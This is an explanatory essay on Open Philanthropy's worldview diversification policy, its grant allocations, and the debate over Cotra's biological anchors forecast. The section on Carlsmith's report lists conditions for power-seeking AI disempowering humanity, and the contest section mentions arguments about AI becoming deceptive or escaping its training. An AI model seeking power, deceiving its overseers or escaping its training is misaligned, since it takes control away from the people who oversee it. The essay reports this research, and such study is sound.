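Karnofsky, who was then running Open Philanthropy, explained the policy in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) and illustrated the problem with two causes. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns are then about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the charity for someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's. They are still 100 times as cost-effective for someone who values the human year 100 times as much, but worthless for someone who thinks hens don't matter.

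Karnofsky gave several reasons for spreading the money across worldviews, although he agreed that a charitable funder has no equivalent of bankruptcy to fear and should aim for the highest expected value. Those two points seem to favour spending everything on the best guess.

Karnofsky's argument for dividing the money rested partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares to give and ten worldviews to choose from, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Giving one share to each produces 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best produces only 5 × 2 = 10. With these returns, concentrating the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Anyone who gives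 a hen 1% of the weight of a person would put the hen campaigns well above that threshold. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of several orders of magnitude would defeat the argument. It therefore depends less on the arithmetic than on his judgement that the plausible worldviews were "in the same ballpark" once he allowed for doubts about the calculation itself.

He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. If his guess about returns is right, the rich person would lose about half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others would gain far more than they lost. This argument works without a common scale for comparing the different values.

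The remaining reasons were practical. Staff and expertise take years to build, so a funder already working in several fields can expand quickly if it changes its mind about which matters most. It can also advise donors who have different best guesses, and so influence more of philanthropy. Finally, it can learn more about its own judgement. If it backs ten independent projects that it thinks each have a 20% chance of success, there should be an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten failures would therefore give it reason to doubt its judgement, while a single failure would be very weak evidence.

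Karnofsky thought the policy made no sense for a person giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### Separate buckets of money

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy published a tentative plan for dividing its capital. It described three main worldviews, which differ in whether to judge grants by their effects on the long-term future, by how much they help people in the next few decades, or by how much they help people and animals over the same period.

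The obvious alternative was to compare every grant on one scale, but the choice of unit can determine the result. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a person matters as much as 100 chickens and a 50% chance that a person matters as much as a million. If she measures in human units, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so 200 chickens equal one person. If she measures in chicken units, a person is worth 500,050 chickens on average. The two answers differ by a factor of 2,500, even though her beliefs are the same. Karnofsky, who wrote the update, found human units more intuitive but had no clear principle for preferring them.

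The second difficulty was that some people reject the animal-inclusive view because they distrust calculations based on guesses about moral weight. Averaging the two views with such a calculation would mean assuming that those people are wrong.

The Open Philanthropy update uses a hypothetical case to show what a funder could refuse if it measured all its giving on a single scale. Suppose each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns does as much good as giving people five years of life, and someone finds a way to give people two million life-years for $1 million. This would be 1,000 times better than the usual opportunities to help people but only 40% as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

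The plan was to put money into separate buckets, each with its own standard for grants. The size of each bucket would depend on how credible its worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what deals imaginary representatives of the worldviews would make. For instance, they might agree to give long-term causes more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be surprisingly high. Staff would write down their preferred allocations and discuss the differences, and Good Ventures would make the final decision.

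Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its capital for long-term causes. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year for about five years, mainly for the experience and contacts the work would bring. About 10% of capital would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky found the 10% hard to justify precisely. He thought it would show that the organisation sincerely wanted to help people, while other board members saw it as protection against self-deception.

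### How the argument has changed

The current version of the policy is in Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which draws on the 2016 essay but reorders the arguments.

| | 2016 | 2018 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | No fixed list | Long-term; near-term for people; near-term including animals | Global health and wellbeing; global catastrophic risk; scientific and technological progress; animal-inclusive |
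| Leading argument | Expected value with diminishing returns | No fair way to put all grants on one scale | Values that share no scale |
| How to divide the money | Fund each cause until returns fall sharply | By credence, stakes, imagined deals and practical needs | Generally by how credible each worldview seems |

In 2016, Karnofsky thought values might be impossible to compare, but mentioned this only as a complication for his expected-value argument. Coefficient Giving now treats this incomparability as the most compelling reason to diversify, though it admits the position is controversial. It accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It now offers diminishing returns as a supporting argument for readers who think values can be compared on a common scale.

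The new argument is harder to refute. A critic could answer the 2016 argument by showing that one worldview's opportunities were 100 times as good as another's, but that comparison is meaningless if no common scale exists. The new argument also gives the funder less guidance on allocation. If two values are incomparable, the funder still has to choose between a 50–50 split and a 90–10 split, and that choice depends on how credible each worldview seems to the people in charge. The 2018 formula included stakes, but the current statement gives them no explicit role in dividing the money.

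The argument also fits some pairs of worldviews better than others. People who disagree about whether chickens matter may lack a common scale. But someone who funds vaccines and someone who funds vaccine research often both want to save lives and disagree about which approach will save more. Coefficient Giving's global health portfolio already includes both scientific research and direct aid, under one standard of cost-effectiveness. For such pairs, the case for diversifying has to come from diminishing returns or doubt about the estimates.

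### Institutional reasons

Cotra gave a more practical explanation in a 2021 interview. She was not sure there was a rigorous philosophical case for the policy. She said the organisation was betting heavily on philanthropy guided by careful, roughly utilitarian reasoning, and did not want the success of that bet to depend on one very specific conclusion.

She said the long-term team was trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, and the near-term team the best utilitarian economists. The near-term team compared hundreds of causes, such as air pollution in India, by how many lives they could improve per dollar. The long-term team used such estimates much less, because it often chose problems that only about ten people were working on and spent much of its effort persuading others to join them. A systematic flaw in the long-term team's style of reasoning would therefore leave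 much of the organisation's work unaffected.

Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, has said that if someone assigns probabilities to different views about chickens and multiplies everything together, the answer is likely to be that chickens should get either all the money or none. A small change in one of those probabilities could then move the whole budget. Berger wanted to be able to spend some of the money on chickens without spending all of it.

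### Where the money has gone

Outsiders can only roughly estimate each worldview's share of the money. Jacco (2025) added a second analysis to *Historical EA funding data* after a reader pointed out that the funder's public database might be missing up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The funder's own announcements are more complete, but they mix money approved, committed and directed.

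Karnofsky reports in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that Open Philanthropy recommended well over $100 million in grants in 2017, mostly for AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and science. It recommended about $90 million more for GiveWell's top charities and related work. Conventional global health therefore received at most nearly half of that year's money. The plan was for straightforward charity to get about 10%, but that was a share of all the capital the funder would eventually give away, most of which it had not yet spent.

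Berger reported in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that total giving grew by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments for AI safety at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, so AI safety's share of total giving rose from roughly a quarter to a third. Biosecurity commitments grew from $30 million to $65 million. Grants for people and farm animals came to more than $400 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

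Both sides of the portfolio grew much faster in 2026. By September, the funder was on track to give more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. In July, it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to them over the previous decade.

The 2018 plan for long-term causes partly reflected a change in beliefs, since Karnofsky had come to give that worldview substantially more weight. The reasons for the recent changes are mostly different. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) mainly cites an expected wave of new philanthropic money. If other donors are about to fill the best opportunities, it makes sense to spend now, while saving a life is cheaper, and to help charities grow in time to use the later money. Good Ventures had also long wanted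 to spend faster. To spend so much, the funder raised the most it will pay for a year of healthy life in its global health grants from about $50 to $100.

The GiveWell decision revealed a disagreement between the funder's leaders about diversification. Berger thinks GiveWell's grants add a little useful diversification because they are safer and better supported by evidence than the funder's own bets on policy and research. Otis Reid, who leads its work on global health and wellbeing, thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for this.

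Donors' preferences have moved money too. Good Ventures decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, where its grants had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work, according to a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Another foundation agreed to fund the insect work through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. A worldview's share therefore depends partly on which of its causes the main donors will support, however credible the staff find it.

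### Whether the policy has worked

The argument for keeping options open has some support. Berger worked mainly on global health for years and at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. By March 2026 he had concluded that people who expected rapid AI progress had been more accurate than he was. Coefficient Giving already had AI staff and grantees, and it more than tripled its spending on technical safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But it says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its impact on AI and biosecurity. A funder that had concentrated on AI from the start might have been better prepared.

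The funder also appears to have gained wider influence. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through it in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. But the funder was also recruiting staff to work with donors at the time, so nobody can tell how much its range of causes contributed to the increase.

At the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy claimed only "hints of impact" in its most mature near-term causes. The Coefficient Giving letter claims much more. It credits global health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives, and other grants with improving the lives of over three billion farm animals and helping to fund late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine. These are large successes if the estimates are right, but the estimates come from the funder and the organisations it works with.

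Results are much harder to judge in AI safety. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now trains several cohorts of about 100 people a year. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. This shows that early grants can help a field grow, but the number of researchers doesn't measure how much they have reduced the risk.

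No similar funder with the same money has put everything behind one worldview, so there is nothing to compare these results with. At the global health standard of $100 per year of healthy life, the $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 could instead have bought about ten million healthy years, or fewer if returns fell further. Supporters of the AI grants have to believe either that the grants are worth that much or that the two kinds of good cannot be compared.

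### Animals and the funder's own numbers

In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued that Open Philanthropy's own evidence favoured spending much more on animals, which had received an average of 17% of its near-term funding each year. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for research on how much different animals' welfare matters. Simnegar combined the results with an analysis of cage-free campaigns and concluded that the average campaign was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Even if new campaigns were only a tenth as cost-effective as the average, they would still be 100 times as cost-effective as those charities. Simnegar wanted animals' share of the funding to approach a majority over several years.

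It is hard to avoid this conclusion by rejecting just one of the research's assumptions. If pleasure and pain make up only 1% of human welfare, the figure of 1,000 falls to about ten. The advantage disappears only if human welfare also counts ten times as much as an animal's simply because it is human.

Emily Oehlsen, who led global health and wellbeing grantmaking at the time, replied that Open Philanthropy put the gap between new opportunities to help people and new opportunities to help farm animals at no more than a factor of ten, which was within its margin of error. The funder judged the two kinds of grants by separate standards, and she was unsure whether it should try to equalise them. She declined to publish the moral weights behind her estimate because they were so uncertain.

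Another commenter criticized the research for a version of the problem Karnofsky had described in 2018. If researchers fix the value of a large animal and ask what a small one is worth, a theory on which large brains matter millions of times more adds only a near-zero value to the average. If they fix the value of the small animal instead, a 1% credence in the same theory makes the large animal enormously valuable. Rethink Priorities' researchers replied that some theories imply the opposite, since more intelligent animals might need less intense pain to keep them safe. They agreed that the method might have problems but thought it unclear what should replace it.

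Oehlsen's reply narrows the gap but doesn't remove the objection. If the two causes could be measured on the same scale, a tenfold difference would still be a good reason to move money. In 2026, Coefficient Giving argued that holding its own global health grants and GiveWell's to different standards would waste opportunities to do good. The same reasoning would apply to animals unless a boundary between worldviews separates them from people, so it matters a great deal where the funder draws its boundaries.

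### Where to draw the boundaries

Chappell argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had drawn the boundaries between worldviews in the wrong places. He supports diversification, but thought the worldview that helps only people in the near term had no good philosophical basis. Holding it seems to require thinking that animals don't matter, or that future people don't, and he found neither position very plausible. He also thought, for example, that pain relief for human fetuses belonged with animal welfare because its purpose is to reduce suffering.

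He proposed three other categories: reducing suffering, reliably increasing humanity's capacities, and taking long shots with very large payoffs. Global health would belong in the second, because a healthy child can grow up to contribute to society in ways nobody has to predict in detail. Grants that help people without these lasting benefits, such as some care for the elderly, would have to compete with animal welfare.

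One reader objected that this would change global health work far more than Chappell suggested. A funder trying to increase humanity's capacities might avoid the poorest people, because others could contribute more, and might pay to raise birth rates as well as to save infants. Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that they would probably remain the best place to work, and that he knew of no cheap, proven way to raise birth rates. Another reader thought Chappell had left out the main reason people support global health, which is that they value saving human lives for its own sake.

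That last objection is a good defence of the existing category, but the way the list is divided is still somewhat arbitrary. In 2018 the funder treated scientific research as a bucket kept for practical reasons, and it now counts it as one of four worldviews. Splitting a category should not change its total share, but people who judge worldviews by overall plausibility may not adjust the other shares when they add a new entry.

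### One forecast behind several worldviews

Dividing money between causes does not protect a funder from mistakes within each cause. By Simnegar's count, AI received most of Open Philanthropy's long-term funding in 2017, 2019 and 2021. If the AI grants all depended on the same false assumption about how AI would develop, spending on vaccines would not make those grants more useful.

Coefficient Giving tries to limit this risk by supporting AI work that would help in many futures, and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Most of its AI teams hedge between early and late arrival of transformative AI, while a separate team plans for the possibility that it arrives within a few years. But Coefficient Giving is also making larger bets with fewer checks. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, almost as much as it committed to AI safety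 in all of 2024. A typical grant on AI or biosecurity now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

One forecast can also affect spending under several worldviews. Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on both AI safety and malaria partly because it expects rapid AI progress. In its letter, the funder says its main reason for spending faster on global health is that it expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy. A secondary reason is that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that poor countries need less aid.

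Coefficient Giving recognises part of this risk. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it warns that the new money may never arrive, though it considers a much larger sum equally likely. It also wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself, partly to reduce groupthink. If AI progress stalls, the money spent early on vaccines will still have protected children, but many grants made in expectation of an imminent transformation will have been badly timed.

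## The biological anchors forecast and Open Philanthropy's AI grants

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, came from Open Philanthropy's staff. It put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050, which many people now think is too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that this forecast and an equally mistaken estimate of AI risk had controlled the funder's grants. Several people who had worked with Open Philanthropy replied that neither had done so.

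### How the model works

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she takes to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, to 20–30% a year. She treats computing power as the main obstacle to building it. Epoch AI's summary of the model divides the problem into how much computing power training would take with 2020 methods and how much a developer could afford in each later year.

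Nobody can measure the amount of training needed for a system that does not yet exist. Cotra therefore treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asks how much computation went into producing it. She weights six possible answers, which she calls anchors.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
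| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes between 17 minutes and 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback takes between 12 days and 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
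| None of these | Far more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is very short for a system learning to predict the next word, but might be months for one learning to run a company. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a nematode worm. For comparison, OpenAI used about 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

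The affordability half of the model extrapolates the trends in algorithms, computing prices and spending that the 2022 tournament's forecasters also estimated. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the computation needed only so far, and that the price of computing could fall by at most a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then more slowly, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP.

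Combining the two halves gives a probability of about 8% that a developer could afford the training by 2030, rising to about 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Cotra's caveats

The report describes itself as a work in progress that does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When Cotra posted it online as *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, she warned that it might contain errors and asked people not to share its main graphs on social media. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for very early dates, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might appear, and too low for late dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

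Cotra's forecast spanned a much wider range than the single date people remembered. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her median date for transformative AI as 2090 under her most conservative assumptions and 2040 under her most aggressive. She put the probability of it arriving by 2036 at 2% in the conservative case, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive case.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) says the model's results were close to her all-things-considered view at the time, because other ways of thinking about timelines did little to contradict them. So although she expected errors in the model, she adjusted her own forecast only slightly for them.

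### Why the forecast was too slow

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which graded an updated version that Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had made. Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020–2025 and with projections of what AI companies would do next. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's original model.

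| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Physical computing power | about 2.8-fold (implied by the other two figures) | 3.6-fold |
| Effective computing power | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Effective computing power is the product of the other two rows, apart from rounding. (The figure of 3.6 appears twice by coincidence.) The gap between GPT-3 and the middle of Cotra's range was about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a constant rate of growth, the time to close it is

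Years = 12 / log10(growth per year)

This gives about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms would cut the 22 years to 13, while correcting only the figure for physical computing power would cut them to 18. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow after 2025. The growth behind the 12-year figure cannot last, because spending on training runs cannot keep growing much faster than the economy forever. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, the model's date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

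Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate of roughly 30%, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that nobody has built.

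At 68%, the gap would take 18 years to close, so Cotra's adjustment accounts for nearly four years of the error, and the study itself accounts for about five more. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that of the model's four main parts she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

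Two critics had come close to finding the fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms had little support. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also pointed out that she should have entered key inputs as ranges instead of single values. If she had treated 30%, 68% and 200% as equally likely, the same gap would have closed in 22, 18 or 13 years, and early dates would have looked much less surprising.

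Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who thinks well of the model, thinks its dates were too late mainly because of a different omission. Cotra left out how AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. Davidson's update added this effect, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Alexander notes that the effect had barely begun by early 2026, so it cannot explain why progress was already ahead of the forecast.

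### What held up

Cotra was right that computing power would drive progress. She and Davidson came close on spending growth and the falling price of computing, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Progress also continued smoothly enough to measure in effective computing power. If that grew 10.7-fold a year, developers would have covered about six of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2026. Alexander thinks this fits how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go.

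The anchors are harder to judge. Alexander says that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would give almost the same answer as Cotra's, because the high and low anchors cancel out. He can't tell whether this shows that the method works or that she was lucky. One critic compared her method to that of an economist who arrives at a forecast of ordinary growth by averaging in small chances of the Second Coming and of aliens sharing their technology. The extremes might cancel out, but a government minister would have reason to doubt the rest of the forecast.

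That criticism is fair. The cancellation is not evidence for the middle anchor, which needs its own support and can't be properly tested until someone builds transformative AI. The economist David Roodman's main criticism in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, written before Cotra published, was also of her ecumenical approach to the anchors.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the argument over who was right

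In a December 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. Engineers do things very differently from nature, he argued, so he saw no reason to estimate how much computation an AI needs from how much the brain uses. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make extrapolations from the old ones useless. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, he thought, they would probably find something faster first. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, discussed on the forum LessWrong, includes his own short version of the essay. He says there that neither he nor Cotra knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if he had to name a direction, her dates were too late.

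Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for the direction and for this reasoning, which made dates before 2050 likely whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it. But the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by early 2026, and deep learning had simply advanced faster than Cotra expected. Some readers thought this last point undersold Yudkowsky, because in 2024 AI companies began to get large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which weakened the link between progress and the size of training runs. Others replied that this had easily added about two years of progress but barely changed the longer trend.

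Cotra's forecast has not been proven wrong yet either. Matthew Barnett, a commenter in the discussion, points out that she was forecasting economic growth of 20–30% a year, and his own median date for growth that fast is still around 2045. Another commenter tried to compare Cotra and Yudkowsky directly. He inferred a date of 2028–2030 for Yudkowsky from a half-serious bet and a tweet, and estimated that Cotra would have said about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone. He thought Yudkowsky's forecast would prove better than Cotra's if such an AI arrived before 2037, and gave that a 55% chance.

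Yudkowsky rejected the comparison, saying that it is better to admit ignorance than to say "a bunch of wrong stuff". A forecaster can decline to give a date, but a funder who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive still has to choose between a two-year project and a ten-year one.

The difference between two forecasts can look smaller when we compare their probabilities for a fixed year instead of their medians. In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose a rival had said 40%. If transformative AI arrives by then, the rival will have given that outcome 2.7 times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given that outcome 1.4 times the probability the rival did. Neither result would be strong evidence about whose method is better.

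The model could also produce early dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the value he thought right, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people did not simply admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still play a central part. His experience suggests that the model's structure was more useful than its output, which was the part that depended most on Cotra's guesses.

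### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk

Yudkowsky's other example was Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith listed six conditions for a catastrophe by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones held.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
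| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. Yudkowsky calls the report a blatant case of the multiple-stage fallacy, but the probabilities were already conditional, which avoids the simplest version of that mistake. The dispute is over whether Carlsmith set them too low or left out other routes to disaster. The result is sensitive to the individual probabilities, and raising both of the 40% figures to 70% would give 16%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

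### Whether these estimates controlled the grants

Yudkowsky says Open Philanthropy staff told him that Cotra and Carlsmith were representative of its views, and that such views would govern the chances of funding for his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial money, or had the funder's public backing, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he chose this cut-off because ChatGPT had made such opinions respectable. Evidence that staff had merely tolerated dissent would not change his mind.

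Shah agreed that if anyone had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy around 2020, a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% risk of ruin would be fair. But he thought those figures made little difference to grants for technical research, because people nearly always prefer to act on the worlds they can influence most, which were the ones with shorter timelines and higher risk.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, went further. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years and risks above 10%. He said that many staff thought both were likely anyway, and that most of those making such grants put the risk of an AI takeover higher than Carlsmith did. He added that a funder that really planned for late AI and low risk would have made very different grants.

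The best evidence on this side is a statement Karnofsky published in 2016. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that the cause would otherwise have had a lower priority. This was four years before Cotra's report, so her model cannot explain why Open Philanthropy began spending heavily on AI. The statement also ties the size of the programme to the chance of early AI rather than a median date. Yudkowsky had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance did not excuse the funder. He compared this to an expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as passengers start heading for the lifeboats.

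Karnofsky oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022 and defended it in the discussion. He said he had spent much of his time asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left. He now gives transformative AI more than a 50% chance by about 2031, so he accepts that his earlier forecasts may count as bad. But he denies that bad forecasts prove bad decisions, since a trader can buy and hedge sensibly without fully forecasting the share price. The people with the shortest timelines mostly wanted him to fund alignment research more aggressively and policy less, and he still thinks that would often have been worse.

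Yudkowsky had also blamed researchers in Oxford, who had figures from the time. In 2017, Toby Ord ran an exercise in which eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts for human-level AI without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. This is good evidence that influential people near Open Philanthropy held shorter timelines than Cotra's, but little evidence about how it spent its money, because the forecasters did not run its grants.

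### Influence without control

The second part of Yudkowsky's charge can't be checked against grant totals. He thinks that researchers know what their funder believes and adjust to it, and that people paid to study a remote possibility write papers that do more harm than good. Shah recalled that when he worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, he asked an Open Philanthropy staff member for an opinion and the person refused, to keep grantees from fitting their views to the funder's. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's account of what staff told him, but both could be accurate, since different staff may have behaved differently.

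Shah also agreed that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, though he attributed this more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but would not say so publicly. They feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If that memory is right, outsiders saw Cotra's 2050 estimate but not the earlier dates some insiders were already using.

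The grants to MIRI partly support the view that reputation affected Open Philanthropy's decisions. One participant said that Open Philanthropy had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million for an early grant and chose the lowest figure partly because of the signal a larger one would send. But it later gave MIRI much more, including $3.75 million in 2017 and about $7.7 million in 2020, so concern about appearances did not stop it from funding an organisation with much more alarming views than Carlsmith's.

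Most of the other evidence comes from the recollections of people whose work is under discussion or who had wanted funding from Open Philanthropy. Sorting all the grants made before ChatGPT by how soon each could produce results would help, but it wouldn't be decisive, because a programme that trains researchers is useful whether transformative AI arrives in 10 years or 30.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

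Yudkowsky also cited a contest that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023 to find arguments that might change its mind about AI. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, there were 135 entries, and six winners shared $225,000. One of the two first prizes went to an argument that, judging by financial markets, investors do not expect advanced AI within 30 years. The other went to an argument that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI to become suddenly more capable and escape its training. Other winners argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default, or that systems trained to imitate people were probably safe.

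Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had been less worried about AI than experts. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its views. Yudkowsky thought every prize went to arguments that AI would come later or pose less risk, and he took this as a sign that the funder welcomed only that kind of criticism.

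The pattern is suggestive but hard to interpret without knowing what the other entrants argued. If 80% of the entries leaned towards less alarm and the judges ignored direction, there was a 26% chance that all six winners would lean that way. If only half did, the chance was below 2%. The judges said they did not endorse every conclusion and that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently. The contest also took place after ChatGPT, outside the period Yudkowsky had set for other people's evidence, and its prizes were tiny compared with the funder's AI grants.

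### How far to trust the best available argument

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called biological anchors the best available method for estimating when transformative AI would arrive, but noted that it had little history behind it. Shah called it the worst method except for all the others tried, and granted that the argument is "kind of" crazy in an absolute sense. Another participant in the discussion asked whether it is a mistake to invest heavily in such an argument just because nobody has a better one.

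Weak arguments for a forecast date will exist whether or not the date is right, so finding one is very weak evidence for it. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance and then finds an argument for it. If such an argument had a 30% chance of turning up when the claim is true and a 25% chance when it is false, her credence should rise only to 23%. If the second figure were 5%, it should rise to 60%. Whether the argument is the clearest one available doesn't affect this calculation.

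Shah largely agreed, but said he had meant something stronger by "best available". He gave the model a medium chance of being a generally good framework, though he expected many of its details to change, and thought it should influence people more than their unaided intuitions about how close AI was. He listed many things that would make it more convincing, including more comparisons between natural and artificial devices, repeated for 1950 and 2000, and a theory of why the gap between them should be similar across fields. The existing support was an eight-page document. He doubted the extra work would have been worth the time, since few people could do it and Davidson's research on AI speeding up AI seemed more useful.

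He listed three ways to go wrong with a weak argument: adopting its probabilities directly, ignoring other arguments, and doing things that would cause serious harm if its predictions were somewhat off. He thought a large change of belief or an expensive decision could still be reasonable, because declining to act is also a choice. By this standard, Cotra came close to the first error when she settled on a final view near the model's result. Karnofsky did better with the grants because he kept a wide range of dates and also planned for AI within a few years.

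Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the forecast as obviously wrong but possibly useful to build on. Cotra's caveats partly did this, but they did not tell readers how to use the result. Karnofsky tried to do so in a follow-up essay, arguing that the model was better at setting bounds on when transformative AI would arrive than at picking a date. Used that way, the model needed to show only that transformative AI was likely this century and had a real chance of arriving within 20 years. An error of a decade or two in the median hardly affects either claim, although it could ruin a programme scheduled to deliver results in 2045.

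## AI 2027 and the dispute over using a flawed forecast

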